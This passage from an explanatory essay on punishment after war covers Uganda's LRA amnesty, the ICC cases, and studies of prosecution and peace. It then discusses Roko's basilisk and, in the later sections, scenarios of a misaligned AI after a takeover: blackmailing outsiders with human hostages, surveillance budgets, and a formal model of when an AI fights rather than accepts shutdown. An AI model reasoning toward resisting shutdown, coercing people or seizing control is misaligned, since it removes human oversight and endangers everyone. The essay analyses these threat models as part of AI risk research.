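Okot Odhiambo, one of the four commanders named in the warrants, announced in 2009 that he would defect if Uganda agreed not to hand him over to the ICC. He may not have meant it, but he was asking for a promise that Uganda could not easily make. He never came home, and he died in 2013.

Dominic Ongwen, another of the four, gave himself up in the Central African Republic in January 2015 without any such promise. He had fallen out with Kony and had reason to fear for his life if he stayed. In the example's terms, certain prison is better than fighting on if fighting on is worth less than −10. The ICC convicted him in 2021 of 61 crimes, including murder, rape and the use of child soldiers, and sentenced him to 25 years. The judges took into account that the LRA had abducted him when he was about nine.

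In 2009 Ugandan soldiers wounded and captured Thomas Kwoyelo, a lower-ranking commander whom the LRA had also abducted as a boy. He applied for the amnesty, but the public prosecutor refused to approve his application. In 2011 Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that this was unfair, since the state had pardoned thousands of other rebels. The government kept him in prison and appealed. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not protect people who had committed grave crimes against civilians, so the trial could go ahead. The High Court's special division, which had been planned at Juba, convicted him of 44 crimes in August 2024 and sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

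An LRA officer who followed this case could have concluded that the amnesty's protection depended on how the courts later interpreted it. He could also have noted that Kwoyelo had been captured while fighting, and that surrendering voluntarily still seemed safe for almost everyone. He would have learned little from the trial about the risk to ordinary fighters, but a good deal about the risk to anyone accused of murdering civilians.

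The American Society of International Law reports that ICC judges confirmed 39 charges against Kony on 6 November 2025, although he is still free. Twenty-nine concern crimes he allegedly ordered or committed through others, such as attacks on camps and a school. The other ten concern two women forced to be his "wives". The judges could confirm the charges in his absence, but a trial can begin only if he is in court, according to the ICC's *Kony Case* (2024).

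The Citizen reports that the LRA may have only 12 to 20 fighters left, and that Kony is probably alive near the border between Sudan and the Central African Republic. The US still offers a $5 million reward for him. Early in 2026 attackers raided his camp, and eight of his wives and 13 children escaped, according to Pulse Uganda's *Uganda welcomes back Kony wives and children*. In June a plane brought another 46 LRA returnees to Gulu, half of them children, and allAfrica reports that they were to undergo Acholi cleansing rites before rejoining their communities.

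Uganda now has little to gain by pardoning Kony. A peace deal with him in 2006 might have saved thousands of lives, but with only twenty followers left, he can do little more fighting. If he ever stands trial, the main practical benefit will be to deter other warlords, and his victims will also get justice.

### Whether the warrants prolonged the war

Critics of the ICC argue that it took away Kony's reason to make peace. Local religious leaders also complained that prosecutions undermined their efforts to persuade fighters to accept the amnesty, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). Katan (2023) notes that many people involved in the talks saw fear of arrest as the main reason Kony did not sign. The LRA's insistence that the warrants be withdrawn first supports this view.

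Supporters reply that the Juba talks began only about nine months after the court published the warrants. They think the warrants frightened the LRA's leaders and made it more awkward for Sudan to shelter them. But Sudan's government had less use for the LRA after January 2005, when it signed a peace deal with the southern rebels the LRA had been helping it fight. That alone might have led Kony to negotiate.

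Broache found evidence for both sides. The LRA's violence rose significantly after Uganda referred the war to the court, then fell significantly in northern Uganda for a short time after the judges published the warrants. He concluded that there is no simple trade-off between amnesty and accountability. The fall in northern Uganda could be partly because the LRA was setting up new bases in Congo around that time.

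Critics of the warrants also have to explain why Kony did not make peace earlier. The amnesty was open to him from 2000, and the ICC had no jurisdiction over anything done before July 2002, so for at least two years he could have taken a pardon without fear of ICC prosecution. He kept fighting, perhaps because he distrusted Museveni or preferred commanding an army to living in a village. Lifting the warrants in 2008 might therefore not have persuaded him to sign a peace agreement. The warrants probably gave him some reason to talk and a stronger reason not to sign, but one war is too little evidence to tell how much difference they made.

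The weakened LRA had left Uganda by the time the deal collapsed. Katan describes the north as relatively peaceful from 2008, so northern Ugandans got much of what the agreement was meant to give them. People in Congo and the Central African Republic suffered from Kony's refusal instead.

### Losing leaders who gamble

Expected punishment also affects wars between states. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared what happens to leaders who lose a war in democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which fall between the two. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. Goemans also found that wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime is losing.

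Suppose a losing leader who fights on has a 20% chance of victory, worth 10 to him, and an 80% chance of a disastrous defeat followed by prison, worth −10. Fighting on is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. A dictator who could accept modest terms and stay in power, an outcome worth perhaps 3 to him, would settle. A leader who would go to prison even on modest terms would get −10 by settling, so he would fight on, although his country would very likely lose more as a result. Goemans applied this reasoning to the governments of the First World War in *War and Punishment* (2000).

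The enemy could shorten such a war by offering the losing leader safety, but the threat to him comes from his own people. Neither the enemy nor the leader's successors can easily guarantee how his countrymen will treat him.

### The effect of international courts

Krcmaric studied national leaders around the world from 1960 to 2010. He counted a leader as culpable if the state had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained campaign under that leader. He took 1998 as the turning point because British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet that year, making him the first former leader to be arrested in a foreign country for international crimes. Before 1998, culpable leaders went into exile about as often as other leaders, but afterwards they were about six times less likely to do so than the others.

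An early conference draft, *The Price of Justice* (2014), gives Krcmaric's estimates of how long civil wars last. It counts each pairing of a government and a rebel group as a separate conflict.

| Conflicts that began in | Number | Chance of ending on a given day under a culpable leader, compared with other leaders | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1997 | 268 | 0.79 times | 0.57 to 1.11 |
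| 1998–2010 | 94 | 0.52 times | 0.31 to 0.87 |

After 1998, a conflict under a culpable leader was about half as likely to end on any given day as one under another leader. The estimates adjust for the rebels' strength, foreign support, the country's income and a few other differences. Krcmaric attributes the change from the earlier period to international justice, because only after 1998 were conflicts under culpable leaders clearly less likely to end. But chance could easily produce a difference of this size between the two periods' estimates. The evidence that prosecution made wars longer is therefore weaker than the evidence that it ended comfortable exile.

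Prosecution may also prevent some atrocities. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), reports that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He argues that leaders who want the option of exile have to avoid massacres, so the threat of prosecution discourages atrocities but also keeps guilty leaders fighting. The comparison cannot establish that this threat caused the fall, because much else changed after the Cold War.

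In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice*, Prorok (2017) studied how ICC involvement affected all civil conflicts from 2002 to 2013, considering rebel leaders as well as governments. Active involvement by the court made a conflict significantly less likely to end, but only where leaders faced a fairly low risk of punishment at home. A leader who expects his own government to execute him has little more to fear from the ICC. The finding fits Uganda well, because the amnesty had reduced the danger at home and left the court as the main threat to Kony.

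Leaders feared punishment long before the ICC existed. In an earlier study of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found that leaders who bore responsibility for a war were less likely than other leaders to end it or make concessions, and more likely to fight to an extreme outcome. They were also more likely to be punished if the war went badly.

Other researchers doubt that courts prolong wars. In 2006 Michael Gilligan used a mathematical model to argue that the ICC would deter some atrocities without keeping brutal dictators in power longer. Krcmaric objects that Gilligan assumes other countries can shelter a wanted leader without consequences, whereas Nigeria did face consequences for sheltering Taylor. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink found in 2010 that human rights trials did not make conflict worse, but they studied only countries already moving towards peace or democracy, so their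 result is weak evidence about a leader who is still deciding whether to stop fighting.

### Whether pardons bring the war back

A victor must also consider whether the people it pardons will fight again. *Post-Conflict Justice and Sustainable Peace* (Lie, Binningsbø and Gates, 2007) compares how long peace lasted after civil conflicts around the world. Peace tended to be shorter after an amnesty and longer when the losing leaders went into exile. It lasted slightly longer after trials, but this result was weak.

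Geoff Dancy (2018), in *Deals with the Devil?*, sorted the amnesties granted in internal wars since 1946 by timing and content. Only those passed after the fighting stopped helped keep the peace, and they worked better as part of a peace agreement. Amnesties that covered serious human rights abuses had no visible effect. This partly contradicts the earlier study, which found amnesties harmful on the whole.

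Neither comparison is close to an experiment, because governments tend to pardon enemies who can still fight and prosecute those who cannot. Peace may therefore break down more often after amnesties because the rebels were stronger to begin with. Dancy tried to correct for this, but no statistical method can do so completely.

Uganda passed its amnesty during the war and offered it even to people accused of atrocities. Based on Dancy's findings, such an amnesty should have done little to end the fighting, and Kony did keep fighting. But an amnesty can persuade fighters to leave even when their leader refuses to stop, and 13,605 people left the LRA under this one.

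## Roko's basilisk: punishing people for the past

In 2010 a writer on an internet forum imagined a threat made by someone who did not exist yet. Joseph Kony could hear what Uganda offered him and ask who would keep the promise, but the targets of this threat could do neither.

The writer called himself Roko, and the forum was LessWrong, a site about rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found. Roko imagined a powerful and otherwise benevolent AI that punishes people who knew it might someday exist and did not help create it. He had in mind people who understood the dangers facing humanity but did not give all their spare income to reducing them. If they expected to be punished for this, they would give more, and the AI would be more likely to exist. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing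 the argument supposedly put people at risk.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, though many later accounts present the basilisk as an appeal for donations.

His argument needs five steps.

1. A powerful AI will exist one day and will be able to punish people who knew about it in advance.
2. Those people can predict, before it exists, whether it will punish them.
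3. Some of them help to create it because they predict that it will.
4. This help is worth more to the AI than punishing the others costs.
5. The AI therefore punishes the others, although they have already made their decision.

Commenters on LessWrong mainly objected to the last step. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and punishing them would use resources without changing what they did. The same argument supports ending punishment after a war, but it is stronger here because a defeated army may fight again, while nobody can change whether they donated in 2010. The AI might still punish people to frighten others who could still decide whether to help, or because it enjoyed their suffering, but Roko's argument is supposed to work without either motive.

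### How a past prediction can depend on a later choice

The objection assumes causal decision theory, the view that a rational agent considers only what its act will cause. Lewis relied on this theory when he argued that a state could be right to intend nuclear retaliation and still wrong to retaliate. An AI that followed it would leave alone the people who had not helped, because punishing them would take more resources.

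Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed in discussions on LessWrong, gives a different answer in some cases. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might face. It picks the policy it would have judged best before learning what happened, and follows it even when a particular act does no good. Gauthier's 1984 defence of retaliation has much the same structure.

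*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a closely related theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented in a philosophy journal. On this theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results. These can include results in the past, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048 because they are doing the same sum, although neither affects the other. Someone who predicts an agent by working through its reasoning is like the second calculator.

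The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000 in a transparent box. She puts $1 million in a closed box only if she has predicted that the agent will leave the $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, since nothing it does now can change what is in them, and averages $11,000. An agent that takes only the closed box averages $990,000.

If people today could predict a future AI this well, what they do now would depend on whether it would punish them. The fact that they had already decided would then not be enough to show that punishing them was pointless.

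### When a policy of punishing pays

Suppose, for simplicity, that one person decides once whether to help create the AI. The AI has a 25% chance of existing if the person helps and a 20% chance if they don't. Existing is worth 1,000 units to the AI, and it would lose 10 units by punishing the person for not helping.

For a causal AI that already exists, sparing the people who did not help is worth 1,000 and punishing them is worth 990, so it spares them. An updateless AI compares the two policies as if it did not yet know whether it would exist. If people help, either policy is worth 0.25 × 1,000 = 250. If they do not, sparing them is worth 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 and punishing them is worth 0.20 × 990 = 198.

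| How people respond | Chance of help if the AI would spare them | Chance of help if it would punish them | Value of sparing | Value of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They predict its policy and sometimes give in | 0% | 20% | 200 | 208.4 |
| They can only guess, and are equally afraid either way | 10% | 10% | 205 | 203.2 |
| They ignore the threat | 0% | 0% | 200 | 198 |

The updateless AI punishes only in the top row, where people's help depends on what it would really do. If people are guessing, the frightened ones will help whatever its policy is, so it may as well not punish and save the 10. Yudkowsky made this point on Reddit in 2014, writing that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the threat while it used no resources to carry it out.

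But the fact that punishment uses resources gives people little protection. If nobody would help an AI that spares them, a policy of punishing is worthwhile for the AI if it creates at least a 4% chance of help. If punishing people used only 0.1 instead of 10, as it perhaps could for a very powerful AI, a 0.04% chance would be enough. So against an updateless AI, the objection that punishment wastes resources depends almost entirely on people being unable to predict what the AI will do.

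People very probably can't tell whether a future AI would really punish them. Someone in 2010 would have had to distinguish an AI that would do so from one that only wanted them to think it would, decades before anyone had written either. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Knowing that a future AI might use updateless decision theory doesn't help, because such an AI punishes people only if they can predict what it will do.

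### Refusing to give in

People who could predict the AI might still ignore its threat, and then the AI would have had no reason to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer who has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it were published. She can start a computer program that will publish the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

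A victim who follows causal decision theory pays after receiving the blackmail letter, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer can work this out, so she picks such victims. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse even after receiving the letter, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends it.

Real predictors make mistakes, so some people who would refuse to pay get the letter anyway. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, still less than the $1,000 that a victim who pays is sure to lose. Above 0.1%, refusing costs more than paying, and the victim should pay under the same theory. So even under this theory, ignoring threats is the best policy only if the people making them predict well enough who will give in.

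The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the policy altogether in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In his version, a blackmailer will ruin someone who does not pay $1, and that person is certain never to face such a demand again. People who refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz calls it "insane" to refuse for that reason, because this person is already being blackmailed. He admits he cannot prove this to someone who starts from the other view.

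He also questions the claim that functional agents do better. They receive fewer blackmail demands, but a causal agent who has received one does far better than a functional agent who has. A vengeful causal agent, who would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay her, is also just as unattractive a target as a functional agent. In Frank's example, Smith's anger protects his briefcase in the same way.

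Schwarz's more technical objection applies directly to the basilisk. To use the theory, an agent has to work out what the world would be like if its decision procedure gave a different answer. This means supposing something mathematically false, like a different answer to 6,288 + 1,048, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general method for doing it. It is easy enough to see what would change when a predictor has studied the agent closely, but the theory does not yet determine how much would change, if anything, when a LessWrong reader has a vague idea of some future AI.

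The threatener can have a stubborn policy too. If an AI is certain to punish people who don't help it, even when the threat fails to sway them, ignoring the threat no longer prevents the punishment, and a target who learns of this policy in time may do best to give in. Likewise, a target known to ignore every threat can make the AI give up. Each would therefore like to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents who care only about future consequences may rush into such commitments, with disastrous results if both do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly points out that giving AI agents the power to bind themselves would make their threats more credible as well as their promises.

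Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents can avoid this race. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and will accept nothing less, so a refusal leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky would accept the demand slightly less than five times in six. The demand then brings in a little under $5 on average, so the other person would have done better to ask for the fair share of $5. But this works only if the other person cares about the average. If that person has already irrevocably committed to demanding $6, both will get nothing about one time in six. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but is not confident that the AI systems people build will.

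### Yudkowsky's reaction to the post

In 2010 Yudkowsky answered Roko with an angry comment, partly in capital letters, calling him an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because enough detail would give the superintelligences a motive to do it. He then deleted Roko's post and banned the subject from the site for several years.

Many people concluded that Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong's users believed the argument. In 2014 the journalist David Auerbach wrote in Slate that they were "freaked out". *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that other users had promptly rejected the argument, and attributes the confusion to the ban, which for years kept them from explaining their views on the site.

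Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right. He was indignant that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it, and he worried that some other version of it might work. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people for not helping it exist at about zero, and called deleting the post "a huge mistake".

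He gave this explanation years later, and it suits him, but his original comment partly supports it. There he wrote that the obvious solution was to ignore all such blackmail, although he could not yet prove it formally. His advice not to think about the AI in detail also fits the theory, because people who cannot predict the AI are in the second or third row of the table, where it gains nothing by punishing them.

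### What is left of the objection

The objection on LessWrong holds completely for a causal AI. Such an AI might rewrite itself to carry out its threats in future, because that could influence people who had yet to decide. But it would have no reason to do this for threats against people who decided before it existed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same limit from the victim's side. A causal agent can commit itself now to refusing all future blackmail, but it sees no point in committing when the prediction about it has already been made.

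An argument that an updateless AI would not punish people for the past has to show that those people could not predict the AI, or would not have given in if they could. Pointing out that the past cannot be changed is not enough. The claim that they could not predict the AI is much safer, because it does not depend on whether rational agents always ignore threats.

A human enemy in a war is far easier to threaten than Roko's readers were. People in a besieged city can hear the general's demand, ask for terms and find out what he did to the last city that surrendered. Roko's readers could not ask the AI anything, and they did not know which AI would exist or what it would require of them. A rival AI might also have punished them for helping the wrong one.

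So updateless decision theory gives a victor in an ordinary war more reason to punish than it gives Roko's AI. An updateless victor that had threatened to execute the leaders of any invading state might carry out the threat after capturing them, if the policy had been likely enough to prevent the invasion. But if the victor had known that its neighbours ignored such threats, the policy would not have been worth adopting, and it would spare the captured leaders.

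## What a misaligned AI would gain from punishing humans after a takeover

Roko imagined an AI punishing people who had failed to help it. A misaligned AI might instead take power from people who had fought to switch it off, and it would then have prisoners, as Sulla and Franco did. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines an AI takeover as misaligned systems seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that they largely keep. After a victory that complete, most of the gains that led human victors to keep punishing their enemies would be small. An AI that controlled only part of the world could still expect several of those gains.

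### Obedience and labour

A misaligned AI would gain from hurting people to change their behaviour only while they still made decisions that mattered to it. If it ran the power stations, factories and weapons with its own robots, it would have little reason to care whether people obeyed.

Coercion would benefit an AI that controlled governments and armies but still needed human engineers to keep the electricity on. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a weak AI might make threats and carry them out to get humans to back down. He wrote this in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. An AI in this position would have the same reasons for threats and restraint as the general besieging a city.

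An AI would gain from forced labour only while people produced more than they used. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 30 a year and uses food, housing and guards worth 10. The AI gains 20 a year, which it would lose by killing him or making him too ill to work. If a robot can later do the same work for 5, the worker saves the AI only 5 a year and still uses 10. The AI should then stop forcing him to work, but it also loses one reason to keep him alive. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. People keep the remaining horses because they like having them around.

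The AI might still want people's land, or even the atoms in their bodies. Taking these would be extraction, not punishment.

### Who would be watching

While some humans remained free, an AI could punish those it had already beaten to deter the rest from resisting. After a complete takeover, punishment could deter only other AIs or aliens.

If several AI systems took over together and one wanted to frighten the others, punishing humans would show them little about how it would treat an enemy that could hit back. In the chain-store game, a price war can improve a chain's reputation because an ordinary chain would lose money by fighting one. An AI would lose almost nothing by hurting helpless humans, so a timid AI could do it as easily as a fierce one.

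The other AIs might prefer mercy. Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs would benefit from stable laws and property rights, partly because newer systems could one day overtake them too. He points out that societies do not seize the wealth of everyone over 80, and that if they did, younger people would wonder whether they were next. But the AIs could instead agree on laws that protect only AIs, and then taking property from humans would not make other AIs worry about their own.

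The audience might also include powerful beings far away. Greenblatt thinks some of them may care about human survival and be willing to offer the AI something in return for it. The AI could meet them as it spread through space, or try to predict what they would offer. In a comment on his essay, Greenblatt gave a 75% chance that such deals would lead an AI to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, provided that the AI cares about such deals and nobody offers more for something else. Another commenter replied that these beings might prefer a zoo, or frozen copies of people to study. An AI that did not know what they wanted could store everyone's brain and decide later.

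The AI could also blackmail an outsider who cares about humans. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm people as part of a threat, either its own or one that another system paid it to carry out, and that the outcomes would probably be worse than death. The victims would be hostages, and nothing they did would change what happened to them.

Suppose tormenting hostages uses 1 unit of the AI's resources, and an outsider would give up 1,000 units to prevent it. A threat that the AI would carry out is then worth making if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of success. So an AI could still have a reason to hurt people after a complete takeover, but only if such an outsider exists, can learn of the threat or predict it, and might give in.

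### Guarding people or killing them

Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to build a monitoring system that people could not evade. On this argument, the AI would kill people to incapacitate them, and it could have reason to do so even if humans had no chance of winning by themselves. The argument holds only if survivors could still do serious harm and the AI would rather kill them than guard or disarm them.

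In an online discussion, Greenblatt estimated how closely an AI could watch everyone just after taking over. He assumed that it could process 10¹⁶ tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, in six months. Divided among 8 billion people, that comes to

10¹⁶ ÷ (8 × 10⁹ people × 259,200 minutes) ≈ 5 tokens per person per minute

which is about four words. People in conversation say well over a hundred words a minute, so the AI would miss most of what they said. Greenblatt thought this might be too little, especially if people disguised their plans, and he expected severe logistical problems as well. But he suggested that the AI might need to watch only a tenth of the population, which would give it about 48 tokens per person per minute.

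With a hundred times the computing power, the AI could process about 480 tokens a minute for every person on Earth, enough to follow nearly everything most people say. A commenter on Soares's post argued that an advanced AI society could support several superintelligent guards for each human, because the guards would use few resources compared with the humans' bodies.

Whether the AI spares people also depends on how sure it is that they are harmless. Suppose it values its future at a billion units and keeping humanity alive at 1,000. If guarded humans have a 0.1% chance of ruining that future, the AI loses a million units on average by sparing them, so it kills them. If the chance is one in ten million, it loses only 100 on average, so it lets them live.

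The danger to humans would be greatest just after the takeover, when the AI had the fewest guards and the most to fear. But it might still need human workers then, and an attempt at mass killing could provoke people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. It could instead seize the chip factories and data centres. This would make it much harder for people to build a rival AI, and the AI wouldn't need a guard for every person. The western Allies used a similar method when they kept Germany disarmed but let its people grow rich.

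An AI could make people harmless by killing, guarding or disarming them, none of which requires deliberate cruelty. If it kept hurting people who were already harmless, it would need another reason.

### Deaths without punishment

After a complete victory, the easiest gain for a misaligned AI to get from punishing humans would be satisfying a desire for retribution. An AI that still needed human help would have to postpone its revenge, but one with all the power would give up almost nothing by taking it. Even a weak desire to see its enemies suffer might then be enough to motivate punishment. This would require that training leave the AI with such a desire and that the AI keep it after reflecting on its own goals.

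Greenblatt considers an active wish to harm people unlikely but possible. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might end up with odd preferences about them, although he expects most AIs would settle on less specific goals after reflection. He guesses that such motives, including threats against outsiders, have an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Not all of these motives involve revenge. For example, he includes an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make people approve of it, because he treats such drastic changes as a kind of death.

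But an AI with no wish to punish anyone could still kill everyone. Greenblatt guesses that, on average, about 50% of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. He describes his essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's guess about deaths | His guess about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
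| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes. The average share of people killed is therefore 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

An AI could kill people by accident through industrial expansion. If it built factories and power plants as fast as it could, it might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. It could also kill people during the takeover, because a war or an engineered disease made victory more likely or because earlier attempts had failed. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, since winning without doing so would be harder for it.

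Greenblatt thinks the AI would give up very little by sparing people. It would have to slow its expansion while it moved everyone into shelters, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. That would use up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Digital copies of people's brains might need about a trillionth, though Greenblatt counts copying someone as death if they would object to it even after reflection.

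A slight wish to keep humans alive could therefore save them from industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight wish to do so, either because it cares about people or because it expects someone to compensate it for keeping them alive. He gives a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, it might be racing other AIs for resources, or it might never act on such a minor goal. The chance that a slight wish exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

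Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the comments, he gave perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill most people or do something about as bad to them. He had earlier given about a 25% chance that it would kill a large fraction of people. He also raised his guess for something like extinction from the same cause from 15% to 25%.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Soares explains in his post why an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An indifferent AI would also take the energy stored in plants and animals. It could use the sun's energy as well, and if it built collectors around the sun, the Earth would freeze.

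Christiano replied that the extra resources were only between a billionth and a trillionth of what the AI could have anyway, so even a very weak preference about whether humans lived or died would matter more. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting animals, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they doubt exist. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that a post like Soares's explained poorly why the chance was not 1%.

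Christiano thought three other causes of death were more likely than indifference.

- AIs at war with each other might need to expand quickly or seize what people have, because a few days' delay could lose the war.
- A weak AI might kill people to win or to make sure of its victory.
- An AI might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre, or it might simply dislike people.

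Soares answered that he did not expect long wars between AIs, because one would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He thought an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but would replace people with an improved imitation, much as humans might redesign nature to end the suffering of wild animals. He also said Christiano was answering a different question, since the post was only about an AI that did not care at all.

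Their disagreement is partly about what it means to care a little. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper spends the whole food budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it towards apples. Similarly, an AI that valued humans slightly might always find a better use for the resources that would save them, because even a billionth of the reachable universe is enormous. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that makes someone give up a small share of what they have, however rich they are. He added that even people who believe in maximising total happiness would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy.

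Neither side can yet say which kind of concern an AI would have. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the chance that it would have any at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt put the chance of slight concern at 85%. The reader argued that if developers had made an AI genuinely care about people, it probably would not have taken over. That is a good objection to relying on the AI's kindness, but a weaker one to the possibility that someone else would give the AI something in return for keeping humans alive, which the reader gave a 5–10% chance.

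Levin, another LessWrong writer, replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a much higher estimate. Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average, though most takeovers would kill either almost everyone or almost no one. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die and billions to survive, the AI would have to like humans enough to avoid an easier, deadlier war but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident, which Levin thinks is a narrow range. The argument is weaker if the AI disarms everyone before its expansion does visible damage, because people could no longer fight back.

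Barnett, who is much more optimistic than Levin, argues that if humans are as weak as Soares believes, an AI has almost no reason to attack them, just as the billionaire Jeff Bezos doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker. AIs could become far richer than humans by selling their work, without the risk and expense of a war. This is a good reason not to punish a powerless enemy, but it wouldn't stop an AI from harming people who are merely in its way. Bezos also has to obey the law, while no human authority could enforce laws against an AI after a takeover.

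### Fighting or settling

An AI and humans might make a deal before either side won. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* leaves this possibility out and considers only whether the AI should fight. In its model, the AI earns 1 unit in each period until humans shut it down, which happens with probability p per period. It values a unit in the next period at a fraction γ of a unit now. It can also take over at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. Taking over pays if

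C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of p = 1% per period, the AI can expect 50.25 units if it cooperates and 99 minus its losses from the conflict if it takes over. It therefore fights if it expects to lose less than 48.75 units. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, would fight only if it expected to lose less than about 3.7 units, even if the risk of shutdown were 10% per period.

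In this model, a takeover always succeeds and the AI then earns the same whatever happens to humans, so the model cannot show whether the AI would spare, kill or punish them. But one can apply the same formula to people who have already lost. If they can never shut the AI down, p is 0 and the right-hand side is −1. Attacking them again would then be a mistake even at no cost, because the attack would use up a period of the AI's time.

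If the defeated humans still have a 0.1% chance per period of shutting the AI down, removing that danger is worth up to 8 units to an AI with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If the chance is below about 0.01%, another attack is not worthwhile for that AI. A far more patient AI, with γ = 0.9999, would still attack over a risk of one in ten million if the attack took few enough resources. Under this formula, then, a victorious AI has a reason to incapacitate humans but no reason to punish people who cannot recover.

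The paper also concludes that peace cannot last unless fighting would leave the AI worse off, because humans who expect an attack will try to shut the AI down first. This is not quite right if the AI would neither gain nor lose by attacking, because it would have no reason to abandon peace, so peace could still be an equilibrium. If the AI would gain by attacking, a deal that gave it more than fighting would might still prevent war.

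Barnett thinks a settlement is more likely than a war, because war is wasteful. But a settlement need not be generous to humans. An AI that could exterminate humanity using 2% of its resources would never give up more than 2% to avoid doing so. Humans could negotiate for even less if the AI could win more easily.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining theory of war to argue that humans and AI would find it unusually hard to reach settlements. People have trouble measuring what an AI can do or understanding how it works, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. An AI's abilities could also jump suddenly, which would make it hard to trust promises made before the jump. To make war less likely, Goldstein suggests measuring AI's abilities better, capping how fast AI improves, building AI systems that resemble humans more closely, and giving them a role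 in democratic politics.

Even a peaceful bargain could leave people badly off. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers what humans could get from an AI that does not care about them. It would share resources only because it needed something that people supplied or because they could damage it if talks failed. The share it would give up is at most

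share of its output that depends on humans + share of its output that humans could destroy

Suppose people need 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If 8% of the AI's output depends on them, a bargain can give them enough. If only 1% of its output depends on them and they can destroy another 2%, no bargain will give them that much. Mohseni assumes that both shares shrink as the AI becomes more capable. For example, sabotage that destroys a fixed number of factories matters less to an AI that has built thousands more.

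An AI that no longer needed or feared people would have to care about them. According to Mohseni, it would have to give human welfare a weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, of at least

κx ÷ (κx + 0.63)

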